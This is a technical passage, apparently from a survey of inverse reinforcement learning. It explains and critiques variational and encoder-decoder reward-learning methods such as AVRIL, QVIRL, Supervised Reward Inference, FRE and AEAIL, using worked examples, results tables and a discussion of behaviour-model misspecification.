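Nothing in this loss makes $r_t$ a reward. If every $r_t$ is replaced with $-r_t$, a decoder with the signs of the matching weights reversed predicts the next state exactly as well, and the Gaussian is symmetric around zero, so the loss stays the same. But a policy that maximised $-r_t$ would seek out whatever a policy that maximised $r_t$ avoids. Which sign training produces depends on the random initial weights.

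The loss also does not require the expert to perform well. An agent acting at random would face the same dynamics, so the same latent code would work for any given transition, although the transitions would occur with different frequencies.

The decoder needs the latent variable $r_t$ only for information about the next state that the current state and action don't provide. In the corridor, the state and action fully determine the next state, so $r_t$ can be pure noise. Where the dynamics are random, $r_t$ should encode the chance outcome. Work on latent action models, which have almost the same design, supports this reading. Their encoder compresses the change between two video frames into a code, and their decoder predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code, without access to the action. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*,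 show that under certain assumptions a linear version finds the directions of greatest variation in the sum of the agent's effects and the background noise. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove that if the noise varies in every direction, the code in every optimal linear model contains some of it, because the decoder can get information about the noise only through the code. Kusari's decoder already receives the action, so only the noise is left to encode.

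Kusari nevertheless reported good results. On a 10-by-10 grid where 30% of moves went in a random direction, a map of the learned reward resembled the true one, while Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL failed. The loss does not explain why the two matched. On a pendulum task, with 25 trajectories for training and 5 for testing, the average error of the recovered reward stayed near zero. But a pendulum held upright earns a true reward of almost zero at each step, and the loss centres $r_t$ on zero, so even a meaningless code could have a small average error. Kusari did not train a policy on either reward.

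### Decoding whether an action was optimal

Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, connect the latent reward to the expert through a yes-or-no variable: was this action optimal? Their reward network takes a state and an action and outputs a distribution, from which the method samples a reward $r$. The decoder is a fixed formula that turns $r$ into a probability that the action was optimal:

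$$q(\text{optimal}\,|\,r) = \sigma\big(r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $V$ is the value function of a policy trained alongside the reward. The expression in brackets estimates the action's advantage. Gui and Doshi use it instead of the reward alone because a good action may bring little immediate reward but lead to more later.

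A separate classifier, like GAIL's discriminator, distinguishes expert behavior from the policy's. The reward network is trained to bring $q$ close to the classifier's output. Its training objective also includes a term for the variance of $r$, because this variance bounds the approximation error. The policy then takes a training step on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats.

With near-optimal demonstrations, the policy scored 5,422 on Ant, compared with 5,547 for the expert, 5,321 for GAIL and 4,360 for AIRL. With noisier demonstrations, it beat the expert by 15.6% on Hopper and 11.7% on Ant, but scored below the expert on Walker. In a simulation of a robot feeding a person, it scored 88 compared with the expert's 118, and every other method scored below zero. Gui and Doshi kept the best-scoring model from each run, which favours methods with unstable training.

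All these scores come from policies trained while the reward was changing. The frozen reward may be much less useful because, as in GAIL, an ideal classifier outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the expert. The formula gives 0.5 only if $r = V(s) - \gamma V(s')$, which is pure potential shaping and makes all policies equally good. Gui and Doshi prove that the reward best explains the expert if the classifier ranks the expert's action above all others in each state, but an output of 0.5 everywhere doesn't meet that condition. They also acknowledge that nobody has established how tight their bound is, and that the method may not converge to the optimum.

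### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar's approximate variational reward imitation learning (AVRIL) uses the expert's choices directly and needs no interaction with the environment. The encoder takes a state, optionally with an action, and outputs the mean and variance of its reward. In place of a decoder there is a Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and so defines a policy. Training adjusts the encoder's parameters $\phi$ and the Q-network's parameters $\theta$ together to maximise

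$$\sum_{(s,a,s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} \Big[\log\frac{\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,a))}{\sum_b\exp(\beta Q_\theta(s,b))} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(R(s,a))\,\|\,p(R)\big) + \lambda\log q_\phi\big(Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')\big)\Big]$$

The logarithm of the fraction is the log-probability of the expert's action, and training on this term alone amounts to behavioural cloning. The divergence keeps the reward distribution near the prior. For a standard Gaussian prior, it equals $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2)$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the encoder's outputs.

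The term with $\lambda$ links the encoder to the Q-network. By the Bellman equation, the value of a step is its reward plus the discounted value of the next step, so the Q-network implies a reward of $Q_\theta(s,a)-\gamma Q_\theta(s',a')$. The term is large when the encoder's distribution gives this implied reward a high density. In the corridor, going forward is worth 0.9 in the hall and 1 in the doorway, so the implied rewards are 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0 in the hall and 1 − 0 = 1 in the doorway.

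Adding 10 to every action-value leaves the policy unchanged, so cloning can't distinguish the two sets of values, but it raises each implied reward by 1. If the encoder's means rise to match, to 1 and 2, and its variance stays at 1, the divergence over the two steps rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The objective therefore selects one set of values among many that give the same policy. It also passes the sign test that CWAE-IRL fails, because reversing the sign of every reward would reverse the sign of the action-values and make the expert's actions the least probable.

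The weakness is in the uncertainty estimates. The Q-network holds one set of action-values, but each reward function in the posterior has its own. Chan and van der Schaar call the joint optimisation theoretically suspect for this reason. Suppose the implied reward at a step is 0, the prior is a standard Gaussian and the encoder can output any variance. For $\lambda$ below 1, the objective is highest when $\sigma^2 = 1-\lambda$. More demonstrations of the same step multiply all its terms in the objective equally, so the variance doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. For $\lambda$ of 1 or more, the variance goes to zero.

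*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar sensitivity in a nine-cell grid, using a version of AVRIL that trains on all states. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to less than 0.001 in eight cells, and lowering it to 0.1 brought the distribution close to the prior.

In 2021, AVRIL brought Bayesian IRL to problems far too large for sampling. Chan and van der Schaar tested it on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, where it had to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator and, in a harder version, whether they would also give antibiotics. AVRIL was the most accurate method tested on both versions. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average. On three simulated control tasks, AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level with 15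 trajectories or fewer, though some pure imitation methods needed fewer.

Chan and van der Schaar also froze the reward learned from the medical data and trained a new Q-network on it. The new policy did slightly worse than AVRIL's own. These were easy conditions for retraining, because the new policy learned from recorded transitions and was scored on its agreement with doctors on recorded patients, so it never had to act in a state that its own mistakes had produced. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) later adapted AVRIL's objective to language models.

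### Inferring action-values first

Bajgar and colleagues' method, Q-based variational IRL (QVIRL), models the uncertainty about the action-values and then calculates the rewards:

$$R(s,a) = Q^{*}(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

Computing rewards from optimal action-values takes one step, but the reverse takes a full run of reinforcement learning. In a discounted MDP, each expected reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal action-value function, so a distribution over one determines a distribution over the other.

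The encoder takes a state-action pair and outputs the mean and standard deviation of its action-value, along with a short latent vector. The closer the latent vectors of two pairs, the more strongly the model correlates their values. These correlations matter because demonstrations provide information about the differences between values but little about their overall level. If two values each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.995, their difference has a standard deviation of only 1, compared with about 14 if they were uncorrelated.

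The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL approximates it by a Gaussian with a similar mean and variance, which makes the reward distribution Gaussian too. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}\log p(a|s;\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_R(R;\theta)\,\|\,p(R)\big)$$

The probability $p(a|s;\theta)$ is the behaviour model averaged over the uncertain action-values, computed with an approximate formula. For two actions whose mean values differ by 1.39, with $\beta = 1$ and no uncertainty, the better one has probability 80%. If the difference has a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to about 72%. The equation for $R$ ties rewards to action-values exactly, apart from the approximated maximum, so no separate term is needed. In continuous environments, however, QVIRL needs a weight on the divergence. Bajgar and colleagues also recommend adding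 transitions from outside the demonstrations, so that the model trains on states the expert didn't visit.

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL with AVRIL on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. As the reference, they used ValueWalk, a slow sampling method from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They gave AVRIL the dynamics and tuned its $\lambda$ on separate grids. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

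| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| True return of the policy optimised on the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| True return of the risk-averse policy | 75.8 | 66.9 | 36.7 |

The retraining test optimises a new policy on the mean learned reward in the original environment. AVRIL's reward produced a policy worse than random. QVIRL's reward passed the test, at least in grids small enough for exact planning.

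QVIRL also learned from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations per game, it scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method, scored 20.0 and 740, and AVRIL scored −5.2 and 658. These scores are weaker evidence about the reward, because action-values already rank the actions and an agent can play well without using the reward computed from them.

### What the uncertainty is good for

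A designer who only wants the highest expected return can ignore the spread of the posterior. For a fixed policy, the return is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average over the posterior equals the return under the mean reward. Ramachandran and Amir conclude that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return over the posterior.

The spread of the reward estimates matters when a designer wants a policy to avoid unexpectedly low rewards. Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid in which only one cell had an unknown reward, and a shortcut to the goal led through that cell. By mean reward, the shortcut was worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the policy took the shortcut. Subtracting two standard deviations for uncertainty lowered the shortcut's value to 2.7, and the policy took the detour.

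On the 100 random grids, the benefit was smaller. The risk-averse policies maximised the average return over the worst 10% of reward functions in the posterior. For QVIRL, this raised the worst-case average only from 49.0 to 49.7, measured with ValueWalk's posterior, and lowered the true return by about four points. AVRIL's worst-case average rose far more, but from a much lower starting point.

Uncertainty can also guide which demonstration to request next. When QVIRL chose the starting states for the expert's demonstrations, it learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk over 30 requests, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10.

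### When the model is wrong

A posterior accounts only for the uncertainty that remains if the prior and the behaviour model are correct. In Bajgar and colleagues' grids, the learner used the same prior that generated the rewards and the same $\beta$ that generated the demonstrations. The 90.1% coverage is therefore not evidence about human experts, whose behaviour does not follow a known formula.

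If the learner's model of the expert is wrong, more data can make the learner more certain of a wrong reward. Suppose the expert who chooses correctly 80% of the time has rationality $\beta = 0.5$, which makes the true reward difference 2.77, but the learner assumes $\beta = 1$. With a flat prior, the learner's posterior after 100 choices centres on 1.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. After 10,000 choices, it still centres on 1.39, but the standard deviation is 0.025, so the true value is 55 standard deviations away. Bajgar and colleagues varied $\beta$ in their tests and found it safer to underestimate the expert's rationality slightly than to overestimate it.

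An error in $\beta$ mostly changes the scale of the reward, but other errors in the behaviour model can change which outcomes the learner thinks the expert prefers. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a short-sighted person in a grid who heads for a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In that paper's simulations, the wrong behaviour model caused far more error in the inferred reward than the irrationality itself.

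*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of error than the assumption of a perfectly optimal expert, but that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) finds that even very mild errors in the behaviour model can cause very large errors in the reward. A risk-averse policy does not protect against these errors, because it guards only against reward functions that are plausible under the posterior.

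## Encoding demonstrations as a task vector and decoding a reward

A wrong behaviour model can lead to a wrong reward, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone doesn't contain enough information to learn both the behaviour model and the reward. One alternative is to collect examples of behaviour for which the reward is already known, and train an encoder and a decoder to go straight from behaviour to reward. The encoder takes a set of demonstrations and outputs a latent vector that describes the task. The decoder takes this task vector and any state, and outputs a reward.

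### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two, namely the one that outputs this policy whatever the reward. If the planner is unknown, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. An expert in the corridor who always presses forward fits each of these descriptions:

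| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Maximises the return | 1 for reaching the dock |
| Minimises the return | −1 for reaching the dock |
| Presses forward whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each press of forward |

A robot that maximised the second reward would stay away from the dock. One that maximised the fourth would keep pressing forward after the technician reversed the motor.

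Some ambiguities in IRL disappear if the learner watches an optimal expert in enough different environments. The ambiguity between maximising a reward and minimising its negation can remain, because both produce the same behaviour in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which two exactly opposite rewards explain the same action, and both explanations sound human. Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the stronger hand.

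The usual solution to such problems is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the behaviour also determines the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last two descriptions in the table add only a few lines to the policy's program, so they are close to this minimum. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs to the program, so a person's real reward and its opposite are about equally simple.

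These results hold for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true description is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to include the size of each human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people want and how they err that it cannot get from observing behaviour.

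### The cost of a wrong behaviour model

Most IRL methods make such an assumption by fixing the planner in advance. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows exactly which experts each standard choice of planner tolerates, given unlimited data. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality finds a reward with the right optimal policies if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often, by any margin. Its reward ranks all policies correctly only if the expert is Boltzmann-rational, though the learner may have the temperature wrong. The maximum causal entropy model also ranks all policies correctly if only its temperature is wrong. The assumption of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error.

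The condition on the most frequent action does not hold when the expert makes systematic mistakes. For example, the short-sighted person in *Human irrationality* usually heads for the smaller reward, so a policy optimised on the inferred reward would repeat the mistake.

These results treat a reward as either right or wrong, so they do not show whether a small error in the behaviour model causes only a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it can cause a large one whenever actions are continuous. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible expert who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, and for whom the recorded actions are the most probable. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest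 possible.

The construction changes the expert's policy only around the recorded actions. In the example, the action and the unknown reward parameter are both numbers between 0 and 1. If the parameter is below 0.001, the expert is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick an action within a tiny interval around the recorded one. The interval is so narrow that the overall policy hardly changes, but the recorded action is now overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001. A learner that uses the standard model misses this evidence.

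Hong and colleagues consider such an expert unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring bound. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{expert's policy}\,\|\,\text{assumed policy})\big]$$

so halving the error in the model halves the bound on the error in the reward. The bound requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with $c$ measuring the curvature. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this fails.

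Their experiments agreed with the bound. In one experiment, ten people steered a simulated lunar lander, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers cloned a policy from the combined recordings and treated it as the true expert. As they moved the learner's model of the expert from a near-optimal pilot towards this policy, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. But the only unknown in that reward was one number, the position of the landing pad, and a neural network reward has many more parameters to get wrong.

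Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error as a distance between rewards. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for reaching the dock are 0.02 apart but lead to opposite policies, while rewards of 1 and 100 lead to the same policy. They also point out that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which seldom exists, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when the concavity condition holds. The bound therefore supports working on better behaviour models, but it doesn't show that a policy optimised on the resulting reward will perform well.

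### Supervised Reward Inference

A 2019 method by Rohin Shah, Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan uses tasks with known rewards to train a planner, a network that predicts a person's policy from the reward. It then searches for the reward that best explains a new policy. This works in small grids. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) skips the planner and trains a network to predict the reward from the behaviour. The behaviour can indicate a goal without being an attempt to reach it, as when a person gestures towards an object.

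The training data for Supervised Reward Inference (SRI) consist of many tasks. Each task has a set of recorded trajectories, which need not include actions, and a separate set of states labelled with their true rewards. The labelled states need not come from the trajectories. Let $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N$ be trajectories from one task and $R$ its true reward. Training adjusts the encoder $f$ and the decoder $g$ to minimise

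$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s,\psi)-R(s)\big)^2\Big],\qquad \psi=f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)$$

where $\psi$ is the task vector. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of tasks and, for each one, a random selection of its trajectories.
2. Encode each selection into a task vector.
3. Decode a reward for every labelled state of the task.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error.

In the encoder, a transformer compresses each trajectory into 100 numbers. A set transformer, which ignores the order of its inputs, combines the compressed trajectories into a task vector of 256 numbers. In the decoder, one small network compresses the state, and another computes the reward from the compressed state and the task vector. The encoder runs only once per task, so during reinforcement learning each new state passes through only the decoder.

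When a behaviour is consistent with several rewards, the labels in the training data determine which reward the encoder and decoder learn to predict. If the people in the training data always walk away from the place where they want the robot to go, the encoder and decoder learn to put the reward at the end of the corridor that people walk away from, without any explicit theory of why they do this. If the same behaviour appears with different reward labels, predicting the average label minimises the squared error. For example, when 70% of the training tasks with a certain behaviour reward the dock and 30% reward the hall, the best prediction is 0.7 for the dock and 0.3 for the hall. This is the posterior mean, which Ramachandran and Amir showed to be the reward that gives the highest expected return under uncertainty.

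### The optimality theorem

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough training tasks, SRI does as well as the behaviour allows. The inferred reward converges to the posterior mean in every state and for every set of trajectories that can occur. The policies that are optimal for it approach the highest expected true return that anyone could achieve from the same behaviour. The proof makes these assumptions:

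- The sets of states, observations and actions are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded), and returns are bounded.
- The true reward is a continuous function of the state.
- The network's parameters come from a compact set, and no choice of them makes the output change too abruptly (the functions are equicontinuous).
- The network can represent the posterior mean, and training finds the global minimum of the loss.
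- Trajectories and rewards at deployment come from the same distribution as in training.
- The labelled states come from a distribution that covers the whole state space, except for unreachable states.

The number of labelled states per task can stay fixed, because each new task brings more of them.

The last step of the proof bounds how much value the policy can lose because of reward errors. If the inferred reward is within $\delta$ of the posterior mean in every state, the estimated value of any policy is off by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The value of the policy chosen using the inferred reward is therefore at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ below that of the best policy. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.2.

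This guarantee holds only if the error is small in every state, but training on finite data reduces the average error over the labelled states, which can be small even when the error in one state is large. For example, if the decoder overestimates the reward by 3 in one state out of a thousand and is right in all others, the average squared error is only 0.009. A policy that finds this state and stays there receives 3 units of undeserved reward per step, or 30 in total after discounting.

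Schwarzer and colleagues therefore advise choosing labelled states that cover those the later policy will visit. These should include states the policy reaches while it is still learning. The demonstrations can be few and narrow because they only have to identify the task.

### Results with a robot arm

Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot arm tasks. In the reach task, the arm moves its gripper to a goal position. In the pick-place task, it has to grasp an object and carry it there. Unless stated otherwise, they trained the networks on 1,280 tasks with different goals, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. They then froze the networks and trained new policies on the decoded reward in the original dynamics. A policy scores 1 if the gripper or object is at the goal, 0 if it is as far away as at the start, and below 0 if it is further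 away.

Demonstrations of the pick-place task could be gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without touching the object. SRI scored 0.82 from these gestures, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL scored about zero, because a policy that copies the gesture doesn't move the object.

In a harder set of demonstrations, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of the goal, on the wrong side of the table. SRI scored 0.93 on reach and 0.78 on pick-place, compared with 0.96 and 0.90 for the true reward. The three imitation methods scored between −0.93 and −1.81 on reach because they copied the demonstrations and went to the wrong side. They had no labelled data from other tasks, so this comparison shows how misleading the demonstrations were but doesn't show which algorithm is better in general.

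SRI coped better with behaviour that was consistently wrong than with behaviour that was very noisy. The goal can be inferred exactly from an arm that always heads for a point at a fixed offset from it, but random movements make the goal harder to infer. Even so, SRI did well on the reach task from a single demonstration in which the arm headed for a random place on 87% of its steps.

A fairer comparison is with the 2019 planner-learning method on its own benchmark of small grids, where the simulated people included short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones. Schwarzer and colleagues adapted SRI to take a person's complete policy as input, as the older method does. After training on 5,000 policies with known rewards, SRI recovered nearly all the available return and matched or beat the older method for every type of person.

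The harder robot task needed far more data. These are the scores with the mirrored circles, for different numbers of training tasks and of labelled states per task:

| Training tasks | Reach, 100 states | Reach, 10,000 states | Pick-place, 100 states | Pick-place, 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

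Schwarzer and colleagues also trained an encoder to output the goal's coordinates, which they passed to a hand-written controller. With 80 training tasks, this scored 0.76 on pick-place, compared with 0.50 at best for SRI. So the demonstrations from 80 tasks were enough to learn where the goal was, but not to decode a reward that a new policy could safely optimise. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute the gap to policies that exploited small errors in the reward.

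The researchers attribute most failures to gaps in the labelled states. Where these states missed a region that the policy could reach, the decoder sometimes put a false reward peak there. Pick-place was also difficult because its true reward jumps when the object arrives, which breaks the theorem's continuity assumption. Fitting this jump reduced the squared error most, so the network learned the small rewards for approaching and grasping the object poorly, and the resulting policies often failed to pick it up. The researchers had to gradually increase the share of labelled states from pick-and-place movements from 5% to 20% during training.

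Imitation methods can reduce such failures by keeping the policy close to the demonstrations, but this doesn't help when the demonstrations circle the wrong place. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the policy close to the labelled states instead, or repeatedly labelling the states it visits.

Despite these difficulties, learning a reward can be better than predicting the goal, which works only if the designer already knows that a few coordinates describe the task and has a controller that can reach any goal. A reward can also train a new policy if the dynamics change, although these experiments kept the dynamics fixed.

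### The price of labelled behaviour

SRI needs no behaviour model, but its training data must come from the same kind of behaviour as the demonstrations at deployment. Suppose the network is trained on arms that circle the mirror image of the goal, but a user circles the goal itself. The decoder then puts the reward on the wrong side of the table, and the error is hard to detect because the recording looks like many in the training data. More training data of the old kind would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity still applies, because the same circle fits two opposite rewards and the labels show which is correct only for the people who supplied them.

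Such labels are easy to get in a simulator. In Meta-World, scripts produced all the demonstrations and the simulator's reward function produced the labels, so the results are not evidence about human behaviour. Researchers could record volunteers doing tasks with known scores, but people may behave differently on an assigned task in a laboratory than when they pursue their own aims at home. Researchers could also ask people to score states according to their own values, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes the values people report.

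### Inferring the task without reward labels

Meta-IRL also learns from many related tasks, but without reward labels. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the general setting, in which tasks share states and actions but may differ in starting states, dynamics and rewards. A latent task variable represents these differences. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, let only the reward vary. Their training data mix demonstrations from different tasks, with no record of which task each one belongs to.

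An encoder $q(m|\tau)$ infers the task variable $m$ from a demonstration $\tau$. The reward $f(s,a,m)$ and the policy $\pi(a|s,m)$ both take $m$ as an extra input, and otherwise train like AIRL's. On its own, this design could fail because nothing prevents the networks from ignoring $m$. Yu and colleagues therefore add a term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau\sim p_\theta(\tau|m)}\big[\log q(m|\tau)\big]$$

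Here $p_\theta(\tau|m)$ is the distribution of trajectories that the learned reward produces for task $m$. The term is high if the encoder can recover $m$ from these trajectories. Suppose half of the demonstrations in the corridor go to the dock and half stay in the hall. If the reward ignores $m$, the distribution of trajectories is the same for both values of $m$ and the encoder can only guess, which gives $\log\tfrac12$, or −0.69. If the reward favours the dock for one value of $m$ and the hall for the other, the encoder can identify $m$ every time and the term rises to 0.

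After training, one demonstration of a new task is enough to infer $m$ and obtain a reward. Yu and colleagues report that this worked on four simulated control problems, including a maze and a robot arm that pushes objects.

Yu and colleagues' method needs fewer labels, but it assumes that every demonstrator follows a fixed behaviour model, the maximum entropy model, so most of the behaviour must be close to optimal for its task. The encoder can learn how tasks differ without labels, but it can't learn that people mean the opposite of what they do. If the demonstrations showed arms circling the wrong side of the table, for example, the method would sort the circles correctly by location and then reward circling there.

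### Encoding samples of a reward function

Functional Reward Encoding (FRE) removes the demonstrator altogether. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, give the encoder a handful of states together with their rewards. The decoder then has to predict the rewards of other states. For a reward function $\eta$, training maximises

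$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}\log q\big(\eta(s_k)\,|\,s_k,z\big)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\,|\,\text{scored states})\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big)\Big]$$

where $z$ is the task vector, the states $s_k$ are different from those the encoder received, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the compression. The objective has the same form as the VAE's evidence lower bound, except that the decoder reconstructs a function at new points and not the encoder's own input.

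The reward functions for training are generated at random, so they need no human labels. Frans and colleagues use an equal mixture of three kinds: rewards for reaching a single state, random linear functions and small random neural networks. Completely random functions would not work, because the rewards of some states would carry no information about the rewards of others.

Once the encoder has converged, Frans and colleagues freeze it and train a policy that takes $z$ as an extra input. The policy learns from recorded transitions, and its reward at each step is the generated function $\eta$, not the decoder's prediction. The decoder is used only to train the encoder, so its errors can't mislead the policy directly, whereas in SRI they can. For a new task, a user scores a few states, the encoder computes $z$, and the policy acts without further training. On simulated walking, maze and kitchen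 tasks, this approach matched or outperformed earlier methods for learning from recorded data.

The task vector is the remaining risk. If a user's few scored states all miss the dock, every score is zero, and the encoder can't distinguish this task from one with no reward. The policy may also do poorly on a reward unlike any of the random functions. Because FRE's input is a set of scores, the user must be able to assign a number to a state, which demonstrations were meant to make unnecessary.

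## Reconstruction error and distance to the expert as rewards

Supervised Reward Inference needs reward labels to train its decoder, but several other methods don't, because they compute the reward with a fixed formula instead of decoding it. They first train an encoder, often with a decoder, on a different task, such as reconstructing the expert's states or matching up the stages of several videos. The formula then uses the model's error or the distance between latent vectors.

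Some of these methods can use demonstration videos without recorded actions, and nobody has to specify how the expert chooses actions. But the reward formula depends on an assumption, usually that a low reconstruction error or a small distance to the expert means progress on the task.

### Rewarding low reconstruction error

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning*, keep GAIL's alternating cycle but replace the discriminator with an autoencoder. In their method, AEAIL, the autoencoder compresses and reconstructs a whole state-action pair $x=(s,a)$, and the reward depends on the squared error:

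$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{AE}(s,a)},\qquad \mathrm{AE}(x)=\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))-x\|^2$$

The reward is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0.5 for an error of 1 and 0.1 for an error of 9, so training pushes the policy toward pairs that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

This favours the expert's behaviour only if the autoencoder reconstructs other behaviour badly. Training therefore adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

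$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r(s,a)]$$

which lowers the error on the expert's pairs and raises it on the policy's. Zhang and colleagues also clip the autoencoder's weights, which limits how steeply the reward can change between similar pairs. Under this limit, the policy minimises a version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

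The argument for using an autoencoder is that a discriminator can penalize differences that don't matter. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a cart that balances a pole. Suppose the expert's cart always has a velocity of 2 and the learner's has 1.9, with everything else the same. A discriminator can tell them apart by velocity alone and give the learner a low reward, although the pole is just as steady. An autoencoder that reconstructs the velocity as 2 makes an error of 0.01, so the learner gets a reward of 0.99. At a velocity of 1 it would get 0.5. However, AEAIL also trains the autoencoder to exploit any difference between expert and learner, so the clipped weights may be part of the reason the expert's and learner's rewards stay close.

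Zhang and colleagues report that AEAIL averaged 92% of the expert's score on six simulated locomotion tasks, compared with 83% for a version with a GAIL-style discriminator. When they added random noise to the expert's data, AEAIL still reached 81%, while the best alternative fell to 54%. On Humanoid, whose states and actions have 393 dimensions in total, AEAIL scored 3,721 with noisy data and the discriminator version scored 1,110. A variational autoencoder and a different measure of distance between distributions gave similar gains, which suggests that reconstruction matters most.

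All these scores come from policies that trained alongside the reward. Once the policy matches the expert, the two averages in the training objective are equal for every autoencoder, so the final autoencoder may work as poorly as GAIL's discriminator when frozen and used as a reward. AEAIL's reward, like GAIL's, is always positive, which can inflate scores on tasks where a fall ends the run.

Performance held up across most autoencoder sizes but declined when the autoencoder was too large, possibly because a large autoencoder comes closer to copying any input, which makes its error less useful for identifying who produced the input.

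### Low error far from the expert

A small autoencoder can have the same problem. Suppose a robot's state is the speeds of its two wheels, and the expert always drives straight at speeds from 1 to 3. The expert's states all lie on the line from (1, 1) to (3, 3). An autoencoder with a single latent number can store the average of the two speeds and decode it by giving both wheels that average, which reconstructs every expert state perfectly.

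It also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly, so by AEAIL's formula a speed of 100 earns the full reward of 1. A gentle turn at (2, 3) has an average of 2.5, an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and a reward of 0.67. A policy trained on this frozen reward would avoid the gentle turn, but the reward would not penalise it for high speed.

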